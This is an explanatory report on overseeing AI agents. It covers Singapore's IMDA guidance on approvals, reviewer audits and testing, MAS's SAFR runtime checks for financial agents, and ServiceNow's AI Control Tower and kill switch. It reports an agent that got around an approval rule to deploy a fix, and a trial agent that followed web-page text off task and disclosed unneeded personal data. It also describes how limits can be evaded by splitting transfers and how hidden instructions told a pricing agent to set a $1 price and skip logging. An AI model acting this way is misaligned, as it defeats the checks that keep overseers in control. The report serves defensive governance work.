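A yes-or-no answer suits simple approval requests. For a complex plan, IMDA suggests letting the person edit it before the agent starts. For high-risk actions, the organisation can require a written reason for the decision. Requiring a reason only for approvals might work better, because refusing would then take less effort than approving.

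If the approver is unreachable, or no approval rule covers a new kind of action, IMDA advises denying the action by default. A mistaken refusal usually causes a delay, while a mistaken payment or deletion may be permanent. If silence counted as approval, the agent could act without human review whenever the approver was asleep, as Alice was.

The working group heard of a real case like this. An agent had fixed a bug, but releasing the fix to the live system required approval from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone. The agent found a way around the approval rule and released the fix. A default of "deny" therefore depends on how well it is enforced. An agent that has no credential for the live system until someone approves is much less likely to get around the rule.

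Denying an action can also do harm, for instance when a website is down and the fix has to wait until morning for approval. A deployer can reduce this risk by naming a deputy approver and deciding in advance which emergency steps the agent may take alone, such as switching to a backup.

### CodeBuddy's approval rules

Tencent, the Chinese technology company, supplied IMDA's most detailed case study on approvals. Its engineers use CodeBuddy, an agent that can plan, write, test and deploy code. CodeBuddy's default approval rules depend on the kind of action.

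| Action | Approval | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Read files and list folders | Not required | – |
| Edit files | Required | The current session |
| Run shell commands | Required | Permanently, for that project or command |
| Fetch material from the web | Required | Not stated |
| Use outside tools through MCP | Depends on allow, ask and deny rules, with an extra check when a server is new | Depends on the rule |

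Users or their organisations can change the defaults for each project. Tencent suggests looser settings for a prototype with no access to live systems, and stricter ones for a project that involves passwords or sensitive data.

Letting the agent read files freely removes many prompts and is reasonably safe as long as the agent can't send what it reads elsewhere. Requiring approval for web requests and outside tools therefore also protects the files. The permanent approval for shell commands is harder to justify, because it lasts longer than the approval for edits even though a shell command can do anything an edit can and much more.

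Tencent partly makes up for this with monitoring. If a developer has permanently approved a command that downloads documentation, and the agent later adds an instruction to write an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can prompt the developer for approval again. This works only if the monitor flags the addition as suspicious.

CodeBuddy also explains complex commands in plain language. In Tencent's example, the agent proposes a command to copy and compress a database. CodeBuddy explains that the command will save a full backup in a certain folder, leave the original unchanged and ask for the database password. It describes this as "a read-only operation", which is true of the original database. But the command also creates a second copy of all the data, so the explanation can distract developers from a risk. Those handling customer data should ask who can open the folder.

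### Override rates and response times

An organisation also needs to know whether its reviewers are paying attention. IMDA proposes tracking how often they reject or change an agent's actions (the override rate) and how quickly they respond. It says a low override rate may indicate rubber-stamping, and a short response time may indicate automation bias or fatigue.

The override rate depends on the agent as well as the reviewer. Let *b* be the share of the agent's actions that are bad, *c* the share of bad actions the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of good actions the reviewer wrongly rejects. The override rate is then *b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f*. If 1% of the agent's actions are bad, a perfect reviewer (*c* = 1, *f* = 0) has an override rate of 1%.

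Much worse reviewers can produce the same figure. Each row below describes 1,000 actions.

| Reviewer | Bad actions by the agent | Overrides | Bad actions that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches everything | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Catches half | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Catches one in ten | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Rejects 1% at random, without reading | 10 | 10 | About 10 |

The first three reviewers never reject a good action. A manager who saw only the overrides could not tell the four reviewers apart. The override rate should also fall as an agent improves, even if the reviewer stays just as careful. Setting a minimum rate would make matters worse, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting requests at random.

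Response times are informative mainly when they are very short. Nobody can read a 200-word request in two seconds, so an approval that fast is good evidence that the reviewer didn't read it. But a slow response may only mean that the reviewer took a break, and a fairly quick one may only mean that the request was clear.

IMDA's third suggestion, looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues', works better if the company assigns requests at random. Suppose reviewers override 1% of requests on average, but one has overridden only 5 out of 5,000, when about 50 would be normal. Differences in the agent's requests can't account for the gap, because every reviewer received a similar mix. The comparison fails if the whole team has stopped reading the requests, because then nobody stands out.

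### Planted test cases

A more direct check is to slip requests known to be bad into the queue and count how many the reviewer catches. IMDA doesn't list this among its ways to audit oversight. Its closest advice is for OpenClaw, where it tells deployers to attempt forbidden actions and verify that human approval works as intended. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers used the same idea.

Planted cases also make the override rate more useful. If reviewers catch half of the planted cases, override 1% of real requests and rarely reject good ones, then about 2% of the agent's requests are bad and reviewers are approving half of those, or about 10 in every 1,000 requests.

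The method needs enough planted cases. A reviewer who misses one bad action in ten has only about a 4% chance of catching 30 in a row, so 30 straight catches are fairly good evidence of a lower miss rate. But a reviewer who answers ten requests a day, one in a hundred of them planted, would need 300 working days to see 30 planted cases. A team of ten would see that many in 30 working days, which is enough to assess the team but not each member.

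The software must prevent planted actions from running and should not report their rejection to the agent, which never requested them. Reviewers should know that the company uses planted cases but not when to expect them. The cases must be as hard to spot as real ones. Reviewers can catch a command to delete everything just by paying attention, but they have to understand the task to catch a permitted email that completes a leak. If planted cases are too frequent, reviewers may become more alert than usual, and the results will overstate their normal performance.

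Even an attentive reviewer needs enough knowledge to judge the agent's action. IMDA advises choosing reviewers with relevant expertise and training them to recognise common failures. X0PA, which sells recruitment software, keeps people in charge of shortlisting and final selection and gives them the agent's scores and reasons. It also trains them to expect mistakes about unusual careers and candidates with little recorded history. Even so, a recruiter who looks only at the proposed shortlist won't see a good candidate the agent ranked 80th. Checking some of the rejected applications would help recruiters find such candidates.

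### Testing the whole workflow

Before deployment, IMDA wants organisations to test whether an agent completes its task, follows policy, asks for approval when it should and handles errors. Testers should also check that it calls the right tools in the right order, with the right inputs and permissions, because an agent that gives a correct final answer may still have opened confidential files along the way.

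A trial by Google and three Singapore government agencies shows why the steps matter. It began in August 2025, lasted about four months and tested computer-use agents on three jobs. In the first job, the agent checked government websites where testers had planted faults, including inactive pages and filler text. CSA's *AI Agents* (2026) reports that the agent identified the faults correctly.

In the second job, the agent tested the safety of chatbots by typing in difficult prompts and recording the answers. It entered the prompts with close to full accuracy, according to Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore AI Agents Sandbox Reveals Efficiency Gains but Also Significant Risks*. But it worked from screenshots and had trouble reproducing long answers. A test that scored only how accurately it entered the prompts would have missed this problem, and the agent could have passed a chatbot based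 on an inaccurate record.

The third job was to help people apply for social assistance. Testers gave the agent personal details that the application didn't need, to see whether it would leave them out. In a significant number of cases it included some of them, and it only occasionally asked first, so a form could look complete and still disclose too much. According to its logged reasoning, the agent sometimes considered the details relevant or assumed it had to use all the information it had. IMDA warns that such reasoning may not reflect the real cause, so testers should confirm the explanation by changing the instructions and rerunning the task.

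The agent also sometimes followed text on a web page and went to a site unrelated to its task. A list of permitted sites would block most of these visits without relying on the model's judgement. CSA's summary describes the results as promising but gives no error rates, and Google makes agents of this kind. The trial is therefore more useful for showing what can go wrong than as evidence of reliability.

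Another test was for leaks between users. Knovel Engineering, a consultancy, logged in to City Developments' internal agent through seven accounts with different access rights and asked about four areas of the business. Its testers approached forbidden subjects indirectly over several messages, for example by using a property account to ask about a hotel's revenue. They compared the answers with those given to authorised users. They also gave the agent partly correct versions of its hidden instructions to see whether it would correct them.

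IMDA recommends repeating tests because agents don't behave the same way every time. A failure that occurs in 1% of runs has an 18% chance of appearing at least once in 20 runs and a 95% chance in 300. In October 2026, IMDA added a starter kit for testing agents, which covers the tools they use, the data they access and the decisions they make, according to *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026). The kit came with a scheme to accredit testing firms, which should help deployers that would otherwise have to assess their own agents.

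### From a small rollout to a shutdown

No test covers everything, so IMDA advises releasing an agent gradually. A deployer can start with experienced users, a few trusted tools or low-risk systems. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, restricted all three when it introduced the coding assistants Windsurf and GitHub Copilot in October 2025. Only its own employees could use them, without MCP connections and on non-critical systems with lower levels of data access.

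During this phase, GovTech built central logging and a controlled way to connect to approved MCP servers, and had testers attack the safeguards. The second phase was beginning when IMDA published the case. It extends the assistants to developers in other agencies, then to vendors and contractors. MCP access starts with the design tool Figma. GovTech also lets users run some commands in a sandbox without approval, to reduce the strain on reviewers.

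It was sensible to introduce the new controls before widening access. But a first phase with few problems is little evidence that the second will go well, since nobody had yet used the assistants with MCP servers or on sensitive systems. A deployer learns more by relaxing one restriction at a time. If it adds users, tools and systems in the same week, it will have trouble telling which one caused a new problem.

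Once an agent is in use, the deployer should log its actions, giving priority to risky ones such as payments and changes to records. IMDA wants the logs to cover users' exchanges with the agent, its tool calls and the model's reasoning. It also wants the logs to be impossible to delete after a failure. Software raises an alert when the agent crosses a set threshold, for example by attempting unauthorised access or calling a tool too often. Statistical methods or other agents can look for less obvious anomalies.

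Alerts can tire people out just as prompts do. If a company's agents make 100,000 tool calls a day and a rule wrongly flags one in a thousand, someone has to deal with 100 false alarms a day. IMDA therefore ties the response to the risk. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, a serious one pauses the agent until a person has reviewed the alert, and a catastrophic failure calls for shutting the agent down and using a fallback. The deployer has to prepare the fallback in advance, since stopping a payroll agent halfway through a pay run leaves some employees unpaid.

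Changes can also invalidate earlier tests. IMDA recommends reviewing an agent when its model, its tools, the business or the rules change, or when its performance declines. Small prompt changes can have a light review, while a new model or greater autonomy may need a full one. A light review could miss serious problems, because rewording one sentence can alter how an agent handles thousands of cases. Rerunning the same tests after every change would be safer than relying on someone's judgement that a change is minor.

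### Users and their skills

IMDA distinguishes people who deal with an organisation's agent, such as customers, from employees who use agents in their work. The organisation should tell customers at the start that they are dealing with an agent, what it may do, how it uses their data and whom to contact if it goes wrong. Workday, which makes software for personnel and finance departments, gives users factsheets that also list what its agents cannot do, such as make hiring decisions.

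The framework also suggests asking users to double-check everything the agent provides. An employee with access to the original records can do that, but a customer asking about a refund usually can't. If the company then blames the customer for relying on a wrong answer, it shifts accountability to the person with the least control. Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act limits some disclaimers, though the working group left open how far companies should be able to disclaim responsibility for what their agents do.

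Employees need training as well as information, including on how agents commonly fail and how to report failures. Agents also tend to take over the entry-level work through which new staff learn a job, and IMDA warns that people may eventually be unable to carry out critical processes by hand. It advises organisations to identify each job's core skills and give staff enough practice to keep them.

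Staff also need practice to oversee an agent well. A payroll clerk who has never calculated a salary can't take over when someone stops the agent, and is unlikely to notice a wrong figure in a request for approval. Having staff run part of the payroll by hand every few months would take up some of the time the agent saves, but it would prepare them to do both.

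## Singapore's financial sector: checks before an agent acts

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued two documents in 2026 that affect AI agents. *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR) is a white paper that MAS published with banks and financial technology companies on 3 July and revised in October. It proposes software that checks an agent's actions before they take effect. The Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management followed on 7 October and cover how financial institutions manage all their AI, including agents.

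SAFR and the Guidelines differ in legal weight. SAFR is not regulatory guidance or a supervisory expectation, as Baker McKenzie (2026) explains, and it does not indicate what MAS may expect in future. The Guidelines do set out supervisory expectations. Breaching MAS guidelines is not an offence and does not lead to a fine, but MAS can count it against an institution when assessing its risk. A bank can therefore choose not to follow SAFR, but it would have to justify ignoring the Guidelines to its supervisor.

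IMDA's framework, which applies to every sector, also recommends enforced limits and human checkpoints, but SAFR is more specific about where the check should happen and what it should produce.

### From a mandate to a payment

Companies have applied SAFR to payments and treasury operations, wealth management, and drafting material for clients, according to the MAS announcement in Caproasia's *Singapore MAS, Financial Institutions & Fintechs Released White Paper on Safeguards* (2026). A treasury team makes sure each of a company's accounts holds enough money for the payments due from it. In this work, agents carry out routine transactions within mandates the institution sets in advance.

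Suppose an insurer gives part of this job to an agent. The treasurer sets a mandate with four terms:

- The agent may move money only between the insurer's own accounts.
- It may move up to $2 million at a time and $5 million a day.
- It may do so only to keep an account above its minimum balance.
- The mandate ends after three months.

The mandate goes into what SAFR calls the controls repository, along with the insurer's other rules. Rajah & Tann's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, a summary of the July version, describes this as a configurable rulebook that also draws on company policy, regulation and product rules. Software can enforce the limits on amounts directly, but it must look up a balance to enforce the third term, so the treasurer also has to choose which system supplies that figure.

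One morning the agent calculates that the account for paying claims will be $1.2 million short the next day. It proposes a transfer from a reserve account, which goes through five steps:

1. A structured record, called the governance envelope, sets out what the agent intends to do, why, and the evidence for it. Here the evidence is the current balance and a list of the claims due.
2. Software checks the agent against its entry in a registry. This comes before every other check, so an unregistered agent gets no further.
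3. A component called the disposition engine retrieves the controls that apply to the transfer and compares the transfer with them.
4. The engine assigns one of four outcomes.
5. An audit log records the proposed action, the rules applied and the outcome. The log is append-only and tamper-evident, meaning that software can add entries but nobody can alter an old one without leaving a trace.

The transfer is within every limit, so it runs without anyone approving it. Other requests from the same agent could end differently.

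| Outcome | Does the action run? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-execute | Yes | Moving $1.2 million to the claims account |
| Observe | Yes, with a flag for monitoring | The same transfer at 3 a.m., when the agent has never made one before |
| Escalate | Only if a person approves it | Moving $2.4 million, which is above the limit for one transfer |
| Deny | No | Paying an account that does not belong to the insurer |

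"Escalate" is a human checkpoint, and the institution decides what triggers it. The insurer could deny every transfer above $2 million instead of escalating it, which would be safer but would make the agent useless when a large claim came in. If it escalates, it also has to decide who receives the request and what happens if nobody answers. IMDA's advice to refuse by default would suit most transfers, though leaving a claim unpaid also does harm.

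"Observe" is less cautious than it sounds, so an institution should use it only for actions that it can reverse. If the agent moves money between the insurer's own accounts, someone who sees the flag an hour later can move it back, but if the agent pays an outsider, the money may be gone.

### Are agents too fast for people to review?

SAFR is based on the premise that people can't keep up with agents. Akka's *Industries — Financial Services*, a software vendor's page, quotes the July version as saying that the volume and speed of agents' decisions "make traditional per-action oversight operationally impossible". The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, also warned in June that risks from autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed", as reported in The Business Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026).

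The premise is right for high volumes. In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people took a median of 23 seconds to judge a request when they saw its exact details. At that rate, reviewing 50,000 payments a day would take about 320 hours, the daily work of 40 full-time staff. If the software escalated 1% of the payments, reviewing those would take just over three hours.

But human review is not always "impossible". The insurer's agent might make only 40 transfers a day, and one person could review those in 15 minutes. A person could also review much of the work in wealth management, where an agent may spend an hour on documents for one client.

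Speed is also partly the institution's choice. Unlike a card payment at a till, a transfer that covers tomorrow's claims can wait until later in the day. The insurer could cap the number of transfers per hour or hold large ones until a set time, to give people a chance to step in.

A better argument for SAFR, which applies at any volume, is that software can compare an amount with a limit thousands of times, whereas human reviewers get tired or distracted. But software can't detect a problem that nobody wrote a rule about, such as a transfer that makes no sense because the insurer is about to close the account. For an agent that makes 40 transfers a day, the insurer can use both the software and a person who looks over the list.

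### When the mandate is wrong

The disposition engine can only compare an action with the rules it has. Suppose the treasurer enters a daily limit of $50 million instead of $5 million. A malfunctioning agent could then move $2 million 25 times in one day and empty the reserve account, and the log would show 25 authorised transfers.

The controls repository offers some protection because it combines rules from several sources. A company-wide limit on automated transfers would stop the agent sooner, if someone other than the treasurer set it. The insurer could also require a second person to approve each mandate. Mandates change far less often than payments occur, so this would take little time and the reviewer would be less likely to tire.

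A correct mandate can still have gaps. An agent that needs approval to move $2.4 million could instead make two transfers of $1.2 million, each within the limit. This is a small version of the problem Kaptein and colleagues describe, in which permitted steps add up to harm. The insurer could close this gap by requiring escalation once the day's transfers to any one account total more than $2 million.

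A check on daily totals can also fail when an agent makes two requests at once. Suppose the agent has already moved $4 million and requests two transfers of $800,000 at the same moment. Either one would bring the total to $4.8 million, which is within the daily limit, but together they would bring it to $5.6 million, which is over. If the software checks both requests before it counts either, both will pass. To prevent this, it has to reserve the amount against the limit as soon as it approves a request.

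The institution also chooses which actions the engine evaluates. Rajah & Tann call these "in-scope" actions, and an insurer might reasonably include payments but leave out reading files. The agent could then read customers' medical claims without any check, and only a rule on outgoing messages would stop it from sending them to an outsider.

### When the inputs are false

The checks also depend on the information in the governance envelope. If the agent receives yesterday's balance by mistake, it may propose a transfer to cover a shortfall that no longer exists. The transfer will pass the checks if the software relies on the same outdated balance.

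False inputs are more dangerous when an attacker supplies them. Suppose the insurer extends the mandate to cover bills from approved suppliers, and an attacker sends the agent a forged email saying that one supplier has a new bank account. The agent proposes a payment to that account and attaches a genuine invoice. The payment passes the identity check, because the agent really is the insurer's, and it passes any rule that checks only the supplier's name. A rule that compares the account number with a separate list would stop the payment, but only if the agent can't edit the list.

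How an institution connects SAFR to its agents affects how far it can trust the governance record. Fintech News Singapore describes two methods. In native integration, the agent itself produces the record before each action. In the other, a gateway intercepts an existing agent's requests.

Native integration can capture the agent's reasons, but if an attacker has fooled the model, that same model still writes the evidence. A gateway reads the actual amount and destination from the payment request, which may not include the reason. Institutions could combine the two by taking the facts from the request and only the explanation from the agent. Microsoft and Amazon are among the companies that sell gateways for agents.

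With either method, the payment system should refuse any request without an approval that matches its exact amount and account number. Otherwise an agent could declare one payment and send another, or reach the payment system by a route that avoids the check.

The audit log has a similar limit. Making it tamper-evident exposes later changes to entries, but an entry can still be false when the software writes it. If an agent gives a false reason for a payment, the log will preserve that reason. An investigator could still use the log to find which rule let the payment through and correct that rule.

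### How well SAFR has worked

Fintech News Singapore names Mastercard, Visa, Ant International, Circle, OCBC and its subsidiary Bank of Singapore, and Manulife as the companies behind the use cases. Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026) reports that industry participants have tested SAFR in this work. The MAS announcement credits the treasury agents with greater efficiency, but it does not give figures for how many bad payments the checks stopped or how many good ones they delayed, which a bank would need to decide whether SAFR is worth the cost.

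SAFR probably suits payments better than documents, because software can check a payment's amount, destination and date against a rule. In the wealth management case, where agents review documents and write structured assessments, software can confirm that an agent opened only the right client's file. A person still has to judge the assessment itself, as with OCBC's memos.

Tarry Singh (2026), a practitioner who writes about AI, called SAFR the most useful document on agents he had read that year because it specifies the checkpoints between a proposed action and the ledger. He is right that this is more practical than general advice to form committees. But most of the work is still left to the bank, which has to write the mandates, choose the thresholds and find reliable data.

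Vendors already use SAFR in their marketing. Akka, for example, advertises that SAFR is embedded in its platform for running agents. SAFR is a reference model for institutions to adapt, so such a claim does not mean that MAS has examined the product. A buyer could test the claim by sending payments that should fail.

### Agents that work for customers

A registry can identify an institution's own agents, but customers have agents too. If someone gives a personal assistant agent their banking password, the bank sees only a customer logging in, so it can't apply a mandate to the agent. The agent also gets all of the customer's access, which violates the principle of least privilege.

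In November, MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, told consumers not to share their login details with agents because the safeguards were still too weak. Goh (2026), in *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details, warns MAS chief*, reports that MAS will develop a common "know your agent" protocol, which banks would use to check the identity and authority of a customer's agent. A customer could then authorise an agent to pay one electricity company up to $300 a month and nothing else.

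Businesses face the same problem when their agents deal with other companies, because an outside bank can't consult the insurer's private registry. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees a worldwide system of identity codes for companies. GLEIF (2026) proposes "Agent Mandate Credentials", with which an agent could prove cryptographically who it is and what authority it has. The insurer's agent could then show the bank that it is authorized to move up to $2 million.

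The proposal addresses a real need, but it builds on GLEIF's own identifiers, so the foundation would benefit if banks adopted it. A credential can also prove only that the insurer issued the mandate, so it wouldn't reveal that the insurer had added an extra zero to a daily limit by mistake.

### What MAS expects of financial institutions

The Guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents. MAS's main expectations, as summarised in Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), are that institutions should:

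- oversee AI risks, with clear accountability;
- identify, assess and manage those risks throughout the life of an AI system;
- manage the risks of AI from third parties;
- apply the Guidelines in proportion to their risk.

Proportionality means a small broker whose staff use AI to summarise meetings does not need the same controls as a bank whose agents make payments. It also means each institution judges its own risk, as under IMDA's framework, but here MAS supervises the institutions and can challenge a rating that seems too low.

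The Guidelines take effect on 7 October 2027, but institutions have another year to meet some of the expectations. Benicia Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026) gives the dates for each part, and Digital Policy Alert describes what the parts cover.

| Date | What institutions should have in place | What this could mean for a payment agent |
|---|---|---|
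| From 7 October 2027 | Oversight and systems for managing risk | The board has decided how much risk it accepts, and somebody is accountable for the agent |
| By 7 October 2028 | Life-cycle controls, and the capability to carry them out | Staff have tested the agent, monitor it and know how to take over from it |

MAS's consultation draft of November 2025 would have institutions keep an up-to-date inventory of the AI they use and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how much the institution relies on it. A useful entry for an agent would list the agent's tools, permissions and mandate, and the person accountable for it, as well as the underlying model, because the same model could be summarising meetings in one department and moving money in another.

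The insurer's treasury agent would probably rate highly on reliance, since it acts without approval and staff may lose the habit of doing the work themselves. It would rate lower on impact if it could move money only between the insurer's own accounts. Letting it pay suppliers would raise that rating, so the insurer should rate the agent again whenever it widens the agent's mandate.

The draft's life-cycle controls cover data, human oversight, testing, cybersecurity and third parties, according to Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026). These controls matter most for an agent, but they have the later deadline. The order makes some sense, because an institution has to know which agents it has before it can test them all. But a bank that already lets agents make payments shouldn't wait until 2028 to test them, and MAS's existing technology risk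 rules apply to it in the meantime.

### Agents from outside suppliers

Financial institutions are accountable for the AI in the services they deliver, even if a third party developed, operates or provides it, as CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports. If a supplier updates the model behind a bank's payment agent and the agent starts paying bills twice, the bank is accountable to MAS.

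This is stricter than the working group's view in IMDA's discussion paper that responsibility should generally follow control. The bank did not control the update, but it chose the supplier and can negotiate advance notice of changes. Its customers can do neither. MAS also supervises the bank, but may have no power over a model developer abroad.

Accountability to MAS does not determine who pays for the loss. A customer's claim would still depend on contract and other existing law, and the bank could try to recover its costs from the supplier. SAFR's checks would help because they work without access to the supplier's model. For example, a rule that blocks a second payment of the same invoice would stop the mistake, whatever caused it.

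### Practical guidance and the 2027 consultation

MAS leaves much of the practical detail to Project MindForge, an industry consortium of 24 banks, insurers, capital market firms and other organisations. MAS published the consortium's AI risk management toolkit on 20 March 2026. It contains a handbook and case studies and covers agents as well as older kinds of AI, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector*. SAFR turns the toolkit's general controls into checks on individual actions.

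The handbook's four sections follow the draft Guidelines because MAS was still reviewing consultation responses when the toolkit came out, so institutions should check the handbook against the final text. MAS plans to update the handbook and set up a working group to develop ways to manage the risks of newer technologies such as agents, according to a release reposted by Mondo Visione. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS establishes Future of Finance Institute to scale financial innovation* (2026) reports that the Institute, a new body, will support trials of SAFR and add agent deployment guides to the toolkit.

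MAS plans to consult the financial sector again in 2027 on what further guidance for agents would be useful. It has not committed to new rules or to making SAFR an expectation. According to Fintech News Singapore, MAS chairman Gan Kim Yong defends a principles-based approach that institutions can apply proportionately as AI changes. Principles will go out of date more slowly than detailed rules, but they could let two banks set very different limits for similar agents.

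Ravi Menon, a former head of MAS, has suggested a minimum standard by asking why an agent should have looser boundaries than an experienced portfolio manager (Tan Nai Lun, 2026, *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*). Banks already set limits for their managers, so they could apply these to agents without waiting for the consultation. The limits for agents should arguably be tighter, because a fault in one widely used agent could affect every client of the bank at once, while a manager's bad decision affects that manager's own clients.

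## ServiceNow AI Control Tower: a register of every agent

SAFR first checks an agent against a registry, which helps only if the registry is complete. In many organisations it is incomplete, because different teams build agents on different platforms and software companies add agents to products the organisation already uses. Eventually nobody can say which agents exist, who owns them or what they can access. IMDA calls this agent sprawl.

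In an IBM study, 96% of enterprises said they used agents in some capacity, and 94% said AI sprawl was increasing security risk and complexity. IBM sells software to manage agents, so it benefits from this concern. About 1.2 million people use the US military's GenAI.mil service and have created over 100,000 agents, according to Defense One's *Why the DOW's 100,000 agents need an AI Control Tower*, a page ServiceNow sponsored. One person spending ten minutes on each agent would need more than eight years of full-time work to get through them all.

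ServiceNow sells software for running IT help desks and other internal services. Its customers often already keep a configuration management database (CMDB), a record of their computers, software and services and how these depend on each other. AI Control Tower adds agents, models, datasets and MCP servers to that record.

A list of agents would not have prevented the incidents in Australia and Philadelphia, because OpenAI and Anthropic were running those agents themselves and didn't know what the agents had done. So Control Tower's value depends on what it can do about an agent after finding it.

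### From a list to a kill switch

ServiceNow introduced Control Tower at its Knowledge conference in May 2025. At first it monitored only AI on ServiceNow's own platform, according to the technology news site Techzine (2026). A release that summer enabled it to find AI on Amazon's and Microsoft's agent platforms. ServiceNow then bought three companies whose technology it needed: Veza, which maps who can access what; Armis, which finds devices and software on a network; and Traceloop, which records what agents do as they run. Fortune (2025) reported in December that Veza's access rules would become part of Control Tower.

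On 5 May 2026, at the next Knowledge conference, ServiceNow (2026) announced that Control Tower would discover, observe, govern, secure and measure AI "regardless of where it runs". The expansion, which ServiceNow expected to make generally available in August, added 30 integrations with other companies' products. It also added what chief executive Bill McDermott called "the kill switch", which Fortune (2026) describes as a way to pause, redirect or stop any agent in the enterprise with one action.

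ServiceNow has since renamed the product Super Intelligence Control Tower. In October it added more than 400 connectors for discovery, according to *ServiceNow adds AI agent controls and employee automation tools* (Gillin, 2026).

### What each function can do

Most of Control Tower's functions report problems without blocking anything, and its reach is shorter on other companies' platforms.

| Function | Can it block an action? | Agents on other companies' platforms |
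|---|---|---|
| Discovery | No | Covered where a connector or network monitoring reaches |
| Registration | It can withhold approval | The other platform may still run the agent |
| Naming an owner | No | Same as for ServiceNow's agents |
| Risk scoring | No, but a reviewer can refuse approval because of a score | Same as for ServiceNow's agents |
| Access review | Yes, once somebody or a workflow removes a permission | Depends on access to that platform's permissions |
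| Monitoring | Mostly no, but the gateway can block traffic that passes through it | Good on the big cloud platforms, patchy elsewhere |
| Shutdown | Yes, by stopping the whole agent | Some platforms only |

Suppose a retailer's web team builds an agent to set prices in the online shop, using Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service for running models and agents. An administrator gives Control Tower's Amazon connector a credential and a list of the retailer's Amazon accounts. The connector adds the agents, models and tools it finds in those accounts to the register. It identifies each one by its Amazon ID, according to ServiceNow's *Enterprise AI discovery*. If the web team used an account missing from the list, the connector would presumably not search it.

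A connector for a supplier may not find agents. ServiceNow's *AI Control Tower release notes* (2025, later updated to cover connectors from August 2026) describe one for Anthropic that imports models and the cost per user.

Once the pricing agent is in the register, the retailer can mark it as managed or unmanaged. Unmanaged agents stay in the register but get no risk classification, security features or life-cycle controls. An "AI steward", who looks after the whole register, takes a managed agent through onboarding, assessment, building and testing, and deployment. The software sends approval requests to the right reviewers at each stage, according to ServiceNow's *Exploring Super Intelligence Control Tower* (2026).

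ServiceNow's *AI Without Chaos* claims that development cannot proceed until the approvals are complete, but also that developers build the AI outside Control Tower. So the web team could presumably keep working in its Amazon account while the request waits. To enforce the approval requirement, the retailer would have to set up its release software to block unapproved agents.

The register also needs an entry for each copy of an agent. Vinod Harihara1, a contributor to ServiceNow's community site, points out that a company that records only the product cannot pause the copy running in Europe without affecting the others.

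Every agent should also have an owner. In ServiceNow's scheme, the owner keeps the record accurate and answers questions and approval requests about the agent. This partly provides the central catalogue that IMDA recommends. However, naming an owner does not in itself stop an agent from acting, and the record goes out of date when the owner changes jobs. The retailer could link the register to its personnel records so that a departure automatically creates a task to find a new owner.

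Control Tower compares an agent's inherent risk, before any controls, with its residual risk, after them. It also scores compliance with frameworks such as the EU's AI Act, using attestations that the customer sets. An attestation is a statement that a control is in place. If the web team attests that someone reviews every price below cost, the score improves even if no one does.

Access review comes closer to prevention. Veza's software maps which systems an agent can reach and whether it can create, read, update or delete records there. Control Tower flags agents with high privileges and agents that nobody uses any more. If the map shows that the pricing agent can also delete products, the retailer can remove that permission. The AI Economy (2026), a newsletter whose author attended Knowledge at ServiceNow's expense, reports that Control Tower also starts a review when a supplier's new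 version changes an agent's permissions.

Monitoring mostly happens after an interaction has taken place. An evaluation engine scores interactions for quality and safety, and ServiceNow calls several of its security measures "post-runtime". For some of these measures, the customer can set the share of interactions to sample. If the software samples one interaction in ten, a single harmful interaction has a 90% chance of going unchecked. An attack repeated in 20 interactions still has a 12% chance of never being sampled, so the software could miss it even if it recognises every attack it checks.

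Control Tower can act sooner in two ways. Its AI Gateway handles MCP traffic and can cut an agent off from its tools, but only if the agent's traffic passes through the gateway. AI Passport, announced in October, is a signed credential that lists what an agent may do. In ServiceNow's demonstration, a customer-service agent could make an $18 refund but not a $40 one, because its limit was $25.

### How far the kill switch reaches

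In April, ServiceNow demonstrated the shutdown of a pricing agent much like the retailer's. An attacker used hidden instructions to tell the agent to set the shipping price to $1 and not to log the change. Control Tower detected the instructions and showed which systems the agent could affect. An administrator then approved the shutdown, and the gateway disabled the agent's access to its model and tools. TechTarget's *ServiceNow reintroduces itself as an AI 'security company'* notes that the same process can run without human approval.

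According to the release notes, the switch covers much less than "any agent". It can deactivate ServiceNow's own agents and those on Amazon's Bedrock and Bedrock AgentCore, with "limited support" for Google's Vertex AI. The list doesn't include Microsoft's or Salesforce's platforms, even though Control Tower has connectors for both, so it may be able to detect agents that it can't switch off.

For other agents, a customer can revoke the login that the agent depends on. Control Tower can use the identity company Okta to revoke an agent's session tokens, which are temporary passes to other systems, but only if the agent gets its access through Okta. Okta also has its own kill switch, which an administrator has to operate by hand. According to Okta, the administrator must disable the agent's record, the linked application and the server that authorises it, but this only stops the agent from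 getting new tokens. Someone must also revoke the existing ones.

ServiceNow prefers to match the response to the problem. Bhakti Pitre, who runs its AI security products, would only pause an agent that has stopped producing results. She would "pull the plug" on one that is allowed to give 10% discounts but has begun giving 100%, according to *ServiceNow ties agent containment to business context* (Anthony, 2026). The CMDB can show what else will stop working when the agent does. But stopping the agent doesn't cancel orders customers have already placed at the wrong price.

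### Building, orchestrating and supervising

Forrester divides the software for agents into three "planes" according to the problem each one solves:

- **Building:** the tools developers use to create an agent, which for the retailer means Bedrock.
- **Orchestration:** the software that fits agents into a business process, for example by having one agent propose a price, another check the stock and a manager approve any large discount.
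- **Supervision:** the control plane, which applies the same oversight to agents from every supplier.

Forrester wants supervision kept outside the other two and compares this to arrangements at Airbnb and JPMorgan. Airbnb's experiment platform automatically stops a trial when its results drift too far, using limits that operate outside the service being tested. At JPMorgan, a separate risk function checks the models that product teams build.

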